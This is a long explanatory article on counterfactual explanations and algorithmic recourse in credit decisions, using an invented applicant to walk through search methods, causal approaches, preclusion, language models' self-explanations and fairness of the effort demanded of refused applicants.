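Researchers usually compare methods on four measures. Validity is the share of suggestions for which the model really gives the other decision. Distance is the size of the change, usually on the MAD scale. A third measure counts the features that change, because people find short explanations easier to follow. Closeness to real data asks whether actual people have similar values, for example by finding the most similar past customer. Here are four suggestions for Ana, graded with the first lender's distances:

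| Suggestion | Valid? | Distance | Features changed | Similar real people? | Can Ana do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $40,000 | Yes | 1 | 1 | Many | No |
| Two years in the job | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | Many | Yes, by waiting |
| Card use of 60% | Yes | 1 | 1 | Many | If she can pay down the debt |
| No income, five years in the job | Yes | 5 | 2 | Hardly any | No |

None of the four measures covers the last column. They catch the absurd suggestion in the bottom row, and some search methods keep suggestions realistic, but the income of $40,000 passes every test. The measures also don't show whether Ana would understand the letter. Mothilal and colleagues tried to approximate this by giving a few counterfactuals to a very simple program and checking how well it predicted the model's decisions on similar cases. They stress that such tests can't replace experiments with people.

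### Asking a language model to explain itself

Some organisations may use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to make or support the decision. They may then be tempted to skip the search and ask the model what would have changed its answer.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give correct counterfactuals for their own decisions. They gave seven models three small tasks, such as judging from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task had few enough possible inputs (1,920 for income) that they could collect the model's decision on every one and find the true nearest counterfactual. They then asked the model for a counterfactual to each decision and fed the suggested values back to it in a fresh conversation to check whether the decision changed.

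When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models gave valid answers 97% of the time on the income task, but the changes were far too large. OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers every time on all three tasks. But when asked what would make it predict that a house was worth more than $1.5 million, it set every feature to its largest permitted value in 46% of cases. This is like telling Ana that she would have got the loan if she had been a millionaire with 40 years in her job. Across all models and tasks, only 3% of the answers were the nearest counterfactual.

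The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would work. Average validity on the income task fell to 36%, because the models suggested changes that were too small. The share that matched the nearest counterfactual rose only to 15%. A refused applicant who followed such advice would usually be refused again.

Unstable decisions don't explain the failure. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the question 50 times for one model, 91% of its invalid suggestions failed under every wording. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could also calculate distances almost perfectly. But one of them never tried to predict its own decision in the 30 samples of written reasoning that the researchers read, and telling it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

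*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that validity varied widely across seven openly available models. On 70 invented decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a medical treatment, it ranged from 33% to 90%. On census income it ranged from 0% to 100%, although the model at 0% produced hardly any counterfactuals. The result also depends on how the check is run. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) confirmed 67% of its income counterfactuals in a fresh conversation, but 99% when its earlier answers were still in view. An organisation that checks suggestions in the same conversation will probably overestimate how many are valid.

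Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the models' own judgements. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When the models named their reasons before editing, the edits looked more like what a human would pick but reversed the judgement less often, so a convincing explanation isn't evidence of a valid one. These were judgements about text, and tables of personal data may be harder. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a test that asked for predictions on 20 simple two-feature data sets, together with the rule behind them. The predictions and the rule both fitted the data in six cases. In four, the predictions largely fitted but the rule didn't, and in ten neither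 did.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, a language model's explanation helped a second model predict what the first would decide about a similar case, such as another heart patient. Explanations can evidently carry information about how a model decides and still be poor at locating the exact point where the decision changes, which a counterfactual has to get right.

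The seven models that Mayne and colleagues tested are now well behind the strongest. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the easier task of explaining refusals made by fixed rules, such as those for American public housing and food assistance. In most conditions the models were given the rules. In one case a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which rules out public housing. A small model mentioned only the assets. This was true, but a family that acted on it would have been refused again because of the home.

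When several reasons applied, the five strongest commercial models named enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases. With four or more separate reasons, the average fell to 84%. This measure is generous because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it names would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar V also carried out the advice exactly as written for 13 models, mostly small ones, and it succeeded in only 8% to 56% of cases. That test didn't include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

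Three small models did much better when an ordinary program first worked out every reason from the rules and the prompt included them all, naming enough of them in 95% of cases on average. A lender with a scoring formula can do the same by running the search itself and using the language model only to word the letter. If the language model makes the decision, the lender can at least submit the suggested values as a new application, in a fresh conversation, before it writes to Ana. This will expose an invalid suggestion, but it won't find the nearest valid one. Mayne and colleagues needed 1,920 decisions to find the nearest valid change for two features, and with 20 features there would be far too many combinations to test.

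## Why do the suggested changes come out implausible or unattainable?

A search program can find the smallest change that would produce the desired decision and still give useless advice, because it works only with a row of numbers. Nothing in the row shows that people can't get younger, that hardly anyone keeps an unpaid job for five years, or that changing jobs resets years of service to zero. Researchers have gradually added this kind of knowledge to the search. Each addition removes one kind of bad suggestion, but someone has to supply the knowledge, and only the applicant has some of it.

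### Changes that nobody can make

The basic search formula lets the program change any feature to any value. It may suggest that an applicant become ten years younger or, in an example from Ustun and colleagues, go from five credit cards to half a card. Their list of permitted values prevents such suggestions, but someone at the lender has to use judgement to write it.

Limits are easy to set for yes-or-no features, since a person either has a savings account or doesn't. For a feature such as income, someone must choose a maximum. If it is too low, the program will report that some applicants have no way to qualify when they do. If it is too high, nearly everyone will seem able to qualify, and the program may tell someone on $50,000 to earn $1 million. Ustun and colleagues prefer generous limits, because a lender auditing its model can then spot drastic suggestions by the size of the change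 they require. The lender still has to keep those suggestions out of its letters to applicants.

Some features also don't fit a list that has only two categories, fixed and changeable. Karimi and colleagues point out that a credit score can change but that nobody can set it directly. It rises when a person saves or earns more. If the lender lists it as fixed, the program ignores improvements in the score that would follow from other changes. If the lender lists it as changeable, the program may suggest raising the score directly, which a person can't do. Marital status is a different case, because people can marry or divorce, but Ustun and colleagues count it among the features that a lender should not treat as open to action.

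Such a list usually checks each feature separately, so it can let through a combination of permitted values that hardly anyone has.

### Combinations that hardly anyone has

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) describes a life insurer that advises an applicant with a severe disability to do more sport, and a mortgage lender that tells low-skilled applicants to double their salaries. It also warns that the model's score is less reliable for people who do reach a rare profile, so a borrower might get a loan that she can't repay.

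Their method, FACE, looks for a route through past customers:

1. The program links customers whose records are similar.
2. It gives each link a length, and makes links through thinly populated regions longer.
3. It removes links that break a rule, such as a link between a man and a woman, and any that the applicant rules out, such as getting divorced.
4. It marks as destinations the customers whom the model approves by a comfortable margin and who resemble many others.
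5. It finds the shortest route from the applicant to a destination.

Suppose Ana's lender has three past customers who are somewhat like her. The distances use the first lender's scales from the previous section.

| Customer | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Card limit in use | Score | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 31 | 1.5 | 75% | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Carla | 41 | 1 | 80% | 11 | 1.1 |
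| Dina | 32 | 2 | 70% | 17 | 1.2 |

Carla is the nearest customer with a passing score. But if the program links only customers who are at most 0.7 apart, no chain of customers connects Ana to Carla. Dina is slightly further away, but Ben lies halfway between her and Ana, so FACE suggests Dina's profile. This is better advice because Ana can't raise her income by $11,000, as Carla's profile would require.

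The route is weaker evidence than it looks, because the link between Ben and Dina, two people recorded at one moment, shows only that both kinds of customer exist, not that anyone has ever moved from one position to the other. Poyiadzi and colleagues left checking their suggestions against real changes to later work. They tested FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a smooth series of zeros written by other people.

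FACE's suggestions also depend on its settings. In the artificial data, strict settings produced no suggestion, looser ones produced a good one, and very loose ones produced a bad one. An applicant who resembles no past customer may get no suggestion. The method can also need a lot of memory, because a common version of the software compares every customer with every other. For a million customers, that makes a table with a trillion entries. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore ran it on only a fraction of its data.

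Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, do without the map of customers. Their program learns in advance how common each profile is among people with the favourable outcome. For each applicant it then multiplies the probability of every profile by

exp(−δ × distance − ν × number of features changed)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The lender chooses the weights δ and ν. Suppose 4% of approved customers are like Ana except for a second year in the job, and 6% earn $52,000, have three years in the job and use 50% of their limits. The second profile is more common, but it is 4.7 away from Ana and changes three features, while the first is 0.5 away and changes one. With both weights at 0.5, the first profile becomes about 15 times as likely as the second. With both at 1, it becomes more than 300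 times as likely.

The program then rules out changes to immutable features and changes in a forbidden direction, draws profiles at random, and discards any that the model classifies as refusals or that break known rules of cause and effect. It sorts the rest into groups and suggests one typical profile from each. It found suggestions for every case tested in the experiments. The lender no longer needs individual customers' records when it writes to applicants, an advantage over FACE, which suggests a real customer's profile.

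Someone still has to write the rules, though, and neither method can detect an unattainable suggestion, such as a higher income for Ana.

### One change causes another

If Ana changed employers for a $40,000 salary, the lender would refuse her again because her years in the job would go back to zero. She might instead find a job that pays $42,000, or stay for another year and get a small raise that her employer gives everyone in her grade.

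| What Ana does | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Card limit in use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the new job and reapplies at once | 42 | 0 | 80% | 42 + 0 − 40 = 2 |
| Stays a year and gets a small raise | 31 | 2 | 80% | 31 + 20 − 40 = 11 |

Her new job pays $42,000, which is above the $40,000 target, but the lender refuses her. It would approve her at $31,000 if she stayed in her current job. She would need $50,000 to qualify on her first day with a new employer. At $42,000, she would have to wait about ten months before reapplying, a condition that was not in the letter.

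Barocas and colleagues show the same two outcomes in a diagram and trace them to the gap between features and actions. The risk of a second refusal is greater when the letter leaves out the feature that gets worse. An applicant told to raise her income and cut her debt may not know that length of employment counts, and so may see no reason to avoid changing careers.

The time a change takes also matters. In another of their examples, an applicant could qualify with $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait until he has been in the job long enough. If he needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job immediately, income is the useful feature to name.

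Different actions can also change the same feature. Suppose Ana owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. She can bring her card use down to 60% of her limit by repaying $1,000, or by persuading the card company to raise the limit to about $6,700. The lender probably had repayment in mind, but its formula gives her the same 10 points either way. Barocas and colleagues regard gaming a model as a special case of this gap between features and actions.

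Karimi and colleagues change what the program searches for. Instead of the nearest feature values that would pass, it looks for the cheapest action whose consequences would pass. To work out the consequences, the program needs a causal model, which is a set of equations that give each feature's value from the features that influence it, plus a remainder that belongs to the individual. Their applicant who saves 30% of her salary, and for whom a raise to $85,000 was enough, shows the steps:

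1. The program works out her remainder. Thirty per cent of her present $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of her $25,000 balance is particular to her.
2. It carries out the action in the model, here by setting her salary to $85,000.
3. It recalculates everything downstream. Her balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, which is $28,000.

The lender's model then scores the resulting profile. Karimi and colleagues call such an action an intervention. They prove that, in general, acting on an ordinary counterfactual explanation leads to the profile it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. A person can otherwise reach that profile by also holding the other features in place, but the cost formula leaves out the effort this takes.

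They also allow for different kinds of action. If the applicant borrows money from her family, the loan adds to her balance and she goes on saving as before. A model that set the balance to a new value would remove the effect of her salary on it, as if she had stopped saving.

In a German data set of borrowers, the suggestion from an ordinary search was that a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months should reapply when he was 38. The causal version's suggestion was to reapply the next year for $800 less, with the repayment period predicted to shorten to 22 months without a separate change on his part. Among 50 people whom the model rated as risky, ordinary suggestions required on average 39% more effort than causal ones with one type of model and 65% more with another. However, Karimi and colleagues measured effort roughly, by the size of each change, and their equations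 were rough straight-line fits to the data. The reductions in effort hold only if the equations are right.

The salary example shows how much depends on that. If the applicant saves only 10% of a raise, a salary of $85,000 brings her balance to $26,000. Her total is then $215,000, which is $10,000 short, and the lender refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known. They reply that ordinary methods also rely on a causal assumption, usually a false one, that no feature affects any other. That is a good reason to distrust ordinary suggestions, but the lender still has no equations to use. Karimi and colleagues also treated each action as a change to one feature, and left actions like Ana's change of job, which alters two at once, to later work.

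*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a loan example to show that a lender can't work out how much more an applicant must earn from only a diagram of which features influence which. The loan requires income minus spending to be at least 1, and the applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If her spending stays the same, she needs 0.5 more income. If she spends half of any extra income, she needs 1 more. If she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

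Even plentiful data may not show whether a change would get a particular applicant the loan. In another of their examples, adapted here to a budgeting course, the lender requires a score of 1. Scores centre on 0 among people who haven't taken the course and on 1 among those who have, with the same spread. The course might simply add 1 to everybody's score, or it might also reverse people's positions, so that someone who was 1 below the old centre ends up 1 above the new one. The lender's records would look the same in both cases. But an applicant with a score of −1 would reach 0 in the first case and be refused, while in the second she would reach 2 and get the loan.

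Plečko and colleagues add that a second application is a new event. A student who fails an exam, goes to the teaching assistants' office hours and retakes it two weeks later has the same ability, but may not be as rested or as stressed as the first time. Earlier causal methods calculated how the first attempt would have gone with the extra help. The new method estimates the second attempt, which requires an assumption about how closely the two attempts are related. If the lender has records of the same people before and after they acted, it can estimate that relationship, test the assumption, and drop it if it doesn't fit. A lender that has just started making suggestions will have few such records.

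### The same change costs people different amounts

A general causal model doesn't include circumstances specific to one person, such as Ana's mother. Budde and colleagues ask people to mark the features they can't change and let them rank or score the others by difficulty. Ana could mark her income as something she can't change without telling the lender why.

They tested how this affects the suggestions, using artificial loan applicants modelled on the German data. Each applicant had seven features, of which income, savings, loan amount and loan duration could in principle be changed. The researchers then let each applicant change only a random selection of those four. They compared an exact search, which used the true causal equations and accepted only plausible profiles, with a neural network they had trained to produce suggestions quickly.

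| Features each person could change | Exact search: people with a valid suggestion | Neural network: people with a valid suggestion | Neural network: people with a plausible suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Here a profile is plausible if it is at least as common as the person's current one. When people could change only two features, the exact search found a suggestion for little more than half of them. The neural network found valid suggestions for nearly everybody, but for more than half of those people the suggested profile was rarer than their current one. On data from real loan applicants, the share of the network's suggestions that were valid fell from 88% to 75% when the researchers randomly restricted what people could change.

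Ranking features did less damage than ruling them out. Validity hardly changed when people ranked all four features and excluded none. The share of people advised to change their least preferred feature fell from 85% to between 3% and 4% with the neural network, but only from 61% to between 39% and 49% with the exact search. A ranking doesn't protect someone whose last choice is impossible, so a lender has to ask separately what people can't do and what they would rather not do.

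These preferences were all randomly generated. Real applicants' limits are probably correlated, since someone with no time to earn more may also have no money to save, so the 22% isn't an estimate for any actual lender. It does show that a system that looks nearly perfect when tested against general rules can fail most people once their own limits are included.

### Side effects and uneven scores

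A change can also be achievable but bad for the person who makes it. Barocas and colleagues describe someone considering a job with better health insurance when a lender tells him that he needs more years with his current employer. If he follows the advice, he may get the loan and lose the insurance. Conversely, a higher income may be worth pursuing even when the program rates it as the harder route, because it improves much more of a person's life than access to credit does. The lender knows little about the rest of the applicant's life and couldn't find out without prying.

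One response is to let people try out changes themselves. The American company Credit Karma, for example, offers a simulator in which people can change their circumstances and see the effect on their credit scores. Each person can then weigh the side effects they would have to live with.

A score can also rise and then fall as a feature increases. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job but not those with five or more. An applicant who learns that two years would have been enough, and waits five to be safe, loses that advantage. More debt might also lower the score of a person with a low income and raise that of a person with a high income. Lenders can prevent this by building the model so that the score never falls as a feature moves in the favourable direction. That doesn't help with features that have no obvious favourable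 direction, and it may make the model somewhat less accurate.

Even when the scoring stays the same, a person who makes only part of the suggested change gets no benefit from it. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) mentions research on people who carry out only part of a suggestion and then need a new one. Most of the methods above assume that the whole change is made at once.

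Approval may not be all the applicant wanted, either. A program that looks for changes that would get her approved may find ones that lead to an expensive loan. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept only a low interest rate. If the lender tells her that more income would have been enough, she may not realise that this applies to a high-interest loan, or that for a cheaper one she should have reduced her debt. A lender that chooses the target rate can choose the one that earns it the most.

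### Running 27 methods side by side

Researchers usually test their own methods on data they choose, so the results are hard to compare. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) ran 27 methods on four data sets and four types of model, about 200 combinations in all. Each combination was tested on up to 50 people with an unfavourable decision. No method was best at everything. Here are five methods on a data set about credit default, with a neural network as the lender's model. The program stored each person's features in 20 columns.

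| Method | People with a valid suggestion | Columns changed | Size of change | Distance from the most similar real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' formula | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| FACE | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| CoGS, which changes few features | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CFVAE, which learns to generate realistic profiles | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

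As intended, FACE's suggestions lie closer to real people than those of the original formula, but they require changes nearly three times as large. CFVAE's suggestions are the most realistic of the five methods' and require the largest changes. These averages cover only valid suggestions, so the original formula's average leaves out the 30% of people for whom it failed, who may have needed larger changes.

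The type of model also mattered a lot. On data about whether defendants reoffend, the LARR method found a valid suggestion for everyone when the model was linear and for nobody when it was a neural network. CFVAE's success rate fell from 100% to 38%. On a data set about incomes, FACE produced no result. Running times also varied widely. With the neural network in the table, DiCE took almost six minutes and FACE just over a second.

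The results also show the simplest fault, which is suggesting changes that nobody can make. Declaring a feature fixed prevents this only if the program applies the restriction. The researchers had declared sex and age fixed in the income data, which has 51 columns. With the linear model, four methods still changed all 51 columns, apparently including sex and age, for every person to whom they gave a valid suggestion.

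These comparisons are rough because Ahmed and colleagues mostly ran each method once, with the settings from its original publication, and had to rebuild some methods themselves, including FACE and the original formula. They plan to add causal methods, which the benchmark doesn't yet cover. They expect only studies with people will show whether a suggestion is practical.

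## Who has no way to a better decision, and who has to do more for one?

A search program can suggest changes even to an applicant whom the lender would refuse whatever he did. Ben is a second invented applicant (not the past customer called Ben in the FACE example). He is retired on a pension of $9,000 a year and uses 30% of his card limit. Ana's lender gives him 9 points for income and none for years in a job, and takes off 15 for card use, so he scores −6.

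Even if Ben pays off his cards, he scores 9 and the lender still refuses him. His pension is fixed and he can't go back to work, so he has nothing else to change. This is called preclusion, which means that no action available to a person leads to the favourable decision.

A search with the first lender's scales takes none of this into account. Ben needs 16 more points. Holding a job for 1.6 years would add them at a distance of 0.8, and an extra $16,000 of income would add them at a distance of 1.6. The search would choose the job because it is closer, so the lender would tell a retired man that he needed to have held a job for 1.6 years. The suggestion is valid because the model would approve those values.

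### Listing everything a person can reach

The exact search of Ustun and colleagues can prove that Ben has no recourse, but only for linear scores and with limits on one feature at a time. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, found a way to do it for any model:

1. The lender writes down which features can change and how the changes are connected. For example, two more years of account history also make a person two years older.
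2. A program finds the smallest permitted change and puts the resulting profile on a list.
3. It rules out that profile and searches again, until no permitted change remains.
4. The lender's model scores every profile on the list. If it refuses them all, the person has no recourse.

If Ben can reduce his card use in steps of ten percentage points, his list has four entries:

| Ben's card use | Score | Decision |
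|---|---|---|
| 30% (now) | −6 | Refused |
| 20% | −1 | Refused |
| 10% | 4 | Refused |
| 0% | 9 | Refused |

The proof covers only the actions on the list. If Ben could rent out a room for $1,000 a year and also pay off his cards, he would score exactly 10.

The last step needs only the model's predictions, so it works for models whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and the lender can use the same lists to test every model it is considering. The lists grow quickly with the number of features, so the program makes separate lists for features that don't affect one another and combines the results. If it can't finish a person's list, it can still find recourse but can't rule it out, so when it finds none it flags the person as possibly having no recourse. The method also needs features with a limited number of values, so a lender has to sort incomes into bands.

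The most accurate model can leave some people with no way to be approved. Kothari and colleagues imagine 150 borrowers described by whether they have applied before and whether they are 60 or older, neither of which a borrower can undo. Most people repaid in three of the four combinations, so the most accurate model approves those groups. Of the 42 who were 60 or older and had applied before, 27 failed to repay, so the model refuses all 42, including the 15 who repaid.

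In the same example, a lender can sometimes tell that its model approves everyone in that group just from the number of good borrowers the model wrongly refuses. The group's members all have the same features, so the model either approves or refuses them all. Refusing them all would mean wrongly refusing at least 15 of the 90 good borrowers, so a model that wrongly refuses fewer than 15 must approve them.

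### How common is preclusion?

Kothari and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three public credit datasets and checked everyone each model refused. The datasets covered 5,842 people with home equity credit lines, 1,000 German borrowers, and 120,268 people from a competition called Give Me Some Credit. The models were logistic regression, which is linear, and XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

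| Refused people with no recourse | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The figures are minimums for these models, because the researchers used only limits that apply to everyone, such as age not falling. Ben wouldn't be counted among the people with no way to a better decision, since pensioners in general can take jobs. The researchers also built the models themselves, so the table doesn't show how many people any actual lender shuts out.

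On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally good at telling good borrowers from bad, but the random forest left 31.3% of refused people without recourse and XGBoost left 22.3%. A lender could therefore choose XGBoost with little or no loss in predictive performance. It would still have to test the finished model, because Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained another XGBoost model on the same data that left 53.1% without recourse. Their figures for the other two types of model match those in the table, so the difference probably comes from how they trained XGBoost.

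Ordinary search methods are bad at detecting the problem. DiCE, the program that offers several suggestions, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people whom Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model refused on the home equity data. It found nothing for another 42.7%, though about half of them had recourse. Across all the tests, DiCE and the exact search of Ustun and colleagues gave impossible advice to between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people.

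The impossible suggestions broke rules that connect features, and neither program could enforce those rules. When the exact search applied only simple limits to single features, about 99% of refused people on the home equity data appeared to have recourse under the linear model, although 22.2% actually had none. A loan officer won't always spot such errors by reading the letter, since about 27% of people got a DiCE suggestion that changed five or more features.

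Preclusion can also perpetuate itself. A lender only learns whether applicants repay if it approves them, so a precluded applicant never gets to build the record that would show the model was wrong about him.

A lender that checks only its existing files may miss people who haven't applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look for groups in which nobody can change the model's decision. At Ana's lender, one such group is everybody who has no job, can't get one, and has a fixed income below $10,000. Even if they pay off their cards, their score is at most their income in thousands of dollars, which is below the 10 they need. Anyone who knows the scoring rule can find this group without seeing any customer's file.

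The researchers grouped the home equity data by characteristics that people can't change. In 37.4% of the groups, every known applicant had recourse but some other possible member would not have. A few of those possible members may be implausible, because the method considers any combination of values that falls within the recorded ranges and obeys the rules. So far, the method works only for linear models.

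Lawless and colleagues also tested a published scoring system that Pennsylvania designed for sentencing. It uses 37 features, including age and gender. They assumed that every feature except those two could change, even a person's criminal record. The program still found two groups, defined by age and gender alone, whose members could never be rated low-risk.

### Reasons that lead nowhere

The principal reasons that American lenders must give don't solve Ben's problem. Compared with either of the invented averages used for Ana, he falls short on income and years in a job, so his letter would list those two. Both are accurate, but he can't act on either. His card use, the one thing he can change, wouldn't be listed because it is better than average.

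Lenders with complicated models often pick their reasons with SHAP or LIME, two programs that estimate how much each feature contributed to a result. SHAP divides the score among the features, and LIME fits a simple model to cases close to the applicant's. Cheon and colleagues checked whether changing just one of each refused person's top four features could have reversed the decision. On the home equity data with a linear model, no such change could have reversed it for 77.3% of refused people when SHAP chose the features, and for 92.7% when LIME did.

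Those numbers overstate the programs' faults, because many people had no single feature that would have been enough. Of the people refused, 22.2% had no recourse and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two features together. The fairer comparison is with the people whom a perfect list could have helped:

| Refused people, linear model | One feature would have been enough | SHAP's list included such a feature | LIME's list included such a feature |
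|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

Leaving out features that nobody can change helped only partly. On the home equity data, it raised SHAP's figure from 22.7% to 29.7%.

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to one feature that would reverse the decision. Ana's list for the exact search had two incomes, two levels of card use and a second year in the job. The higher income, the lower card use or the second year in the job would each be enough to get her approved, so income and card use each score one half and years in the job scores 1. All of Ben's features score 0. When every feature scores 0, the lender has to check combinations to see whether the person needs several changes or has no recourse.

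Cheon and colleagues would then give reasons only to people who have at least one responsive feature, and notify developers or regulators about people with no recourse. An American lender couldn't lawfully withhold reasons from the others. Withholding them would also be a bad idea, because Ben could use "length of employment" to argue that the rule shuts out pensioners. Cheon and colleagues accept that explanations also help to expose errors and discrimination, but they think audits and other tools can deal with discrimination separately. That does little for an applicant whose lender hasn't been audited.

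A responsive feature can still mislead if the letter doesn't say which way to change it, or by how much. One person in the Give Me Some Credit data was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, denied her at 55%, and approved her again at 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have got him the loan was a drop of at least $581.

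### Equal approval rates, unequal effort

Some people who have recourse may have to do much more than others to use it. To compare two groups, researchers find the easiest change that would get each refused person approved, then compare the average effort required in each group.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply to Ana's lender, and all of them would repay. The lender approves six men and six women. The four refused men all score 8 and the four refused women all score 0. To reach the approval score through income alone, each refused man would need another $2,000 a year and each refused woman another $10,000.

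Two common fairness tests miss this because they count how many people fall on each side of the threshold, not how far below it they are. One compares approval rates, which are 60% for both groups. The other, equal opportunity, compares approval rates among people who would repay, which are also 60% for both groups.

A third test, counterfactual fairness, is whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that a model can pass this test too and still make recourse harder for one group, because changes may have different consequences for its members. For example, Ana's lender might score a man and a woman identically today. But if he can get a raise from his current employer and she has to change employers to get one, she will lose her years in the job.

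Budde and colleagues found a related problem with audits that assume everyone can change the same features. When they accounted for what each person could change, differences appeared between social groups in how difficult and how plausible the suggested changes were.

An average over refused people can also mislead. Suppose a lender refuses three women who would have repaid and who fall 1, 2 and 10 points short, an average of 4.3. If it then changes its model and approves the first two, the average shortfall among refused women rises to 10, although nobody is worse off. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) instead uses "social burden", the expected effort required of people who are qualified but refused, which is zero if the lender approves every qualified person. If the lender averages over all three women and counts approved ones as zero,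 the figure falls from 4.3 to 3.3, as it should. Equal opportunity doesn't guarantee a small gap in social burden either.

### What it costs to close the gap

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) looked for such a gap between men and women in 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. They linked public records of borrowers' gender to loan repayment data. About 93% of each group kept up their payments, and their credit scores were similar, but the men had higher incomes and larger loans.

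The researchers trained linear models to meet each of three ordinary fairness tests, and in every case the refused women were still further from approval than the refused men. But the difference varied a lot between runs. For the models trained to give equal approval rates, it averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions of effort) to 1 (no overlap).

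Everyone in the data had actually received a mortgage. The researchers counted people as "refused" if the model rated them as likely to default. The model was right only 72% of the time, so most of the people it "refused" must have repaid.

To shrink the gap, Fang and colleagues trained the model with a penalty for unequal average effort as well as for wrong forecasts. One version treated each feature as independent, and the other used an estimated causal model.

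| Training | Cut in the average effort gap | AUC | Yearly interest per approved loan | Expected loss per approved loan | Risk-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 0.724 | $9,972 | $7,251 | 11.5% |
| Independent features, largest penalty | 60% | 0.722 | $9,401 | $7,131 | 10.3% |
| Causal model, smallest penalty | 91% | 0.669 | $9,698 | $8,770 | 3.7% |

AUC measures how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The independent version lowered the lender's risk-adjusted return by about a tenth. The causal version lowered it by about two-thirds, which few lenders would accept voluntarily, though Fang and colleagues note that the return stayed positive.

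The 91% also overstates how much closer men's and women's effort became. The averages came together, but the same measure of the difference between the two distributions fell only from 0.126 to 0.108. This may be because the training made everybody's measured effort smaller. With the independent version, that measure roughly halved, to 0.066.

"Effort" here is calculated from a formula. For a linear model, it is the person's shortfall divided by a number that is the same for everyone, unless the program also applies limits on what people can change. By this measure, Ben needs 1.6 times as much effort as Ana, but he actually has no recourse. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a refused borrower with an income of $92,000 gets five plans with almost identical effort figures. One requires $6,980 more income and another $99,320 more, and all five require him to find a co-borrower.

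A lender might also hesitate to use gender in training, even though the finished model doesn't use it. Fang and colleagues suggest starting with audits and changing the training only where the law clearly allows it. They also suggest that people could challenge effort gaps under the effects test, but that test has not been part of Regulation B since July 2026.

### Does ordinary fairness training help?

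Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether standard ways of making decisions fairer also make recourse fairer. They used five public data sets, four on credit and one on income, with three types of model and three search methods, and generated 3,357 counterfactuals for up to 50 refused people per group. They measured how far each counterfactual was from the person's current values, how many features it changed, and how far it cleared the threshold. They counted a gap between groups only when it went against the disadvantaged group.

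The type of model made no statistically significant difference to the gap between groups, but the search method did. One method suggested the profile of the most similar approved person in the data, and it gave the disadvantaged group the most extra work. This method works badly for people who resemble few approved customers, even if the model would approve them after a small change. Another method, MOC, repeatedly alters and recombines candidate profiles and selects those that do well on several measures at once. It produced almost no gap in distance or in the number of features to change. Part of the gap therefore came from the search method behind the letters, and a lender could remove that part without changing its model.

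They then tried three ways of adjusting the training data:

- Reweighting gives some people's records more influence. On the home equity data it brought approval rates among qualified people into line for the linear model, but across the tests it raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121.
- Uniform resampling copies records from under-represented groups, and it raised the gap to 0.0125.
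- Preferential resampling copies or removes records near the threshold. It cut the gap in how far suggestions cleared the threshold from 0.200 to 0.093.

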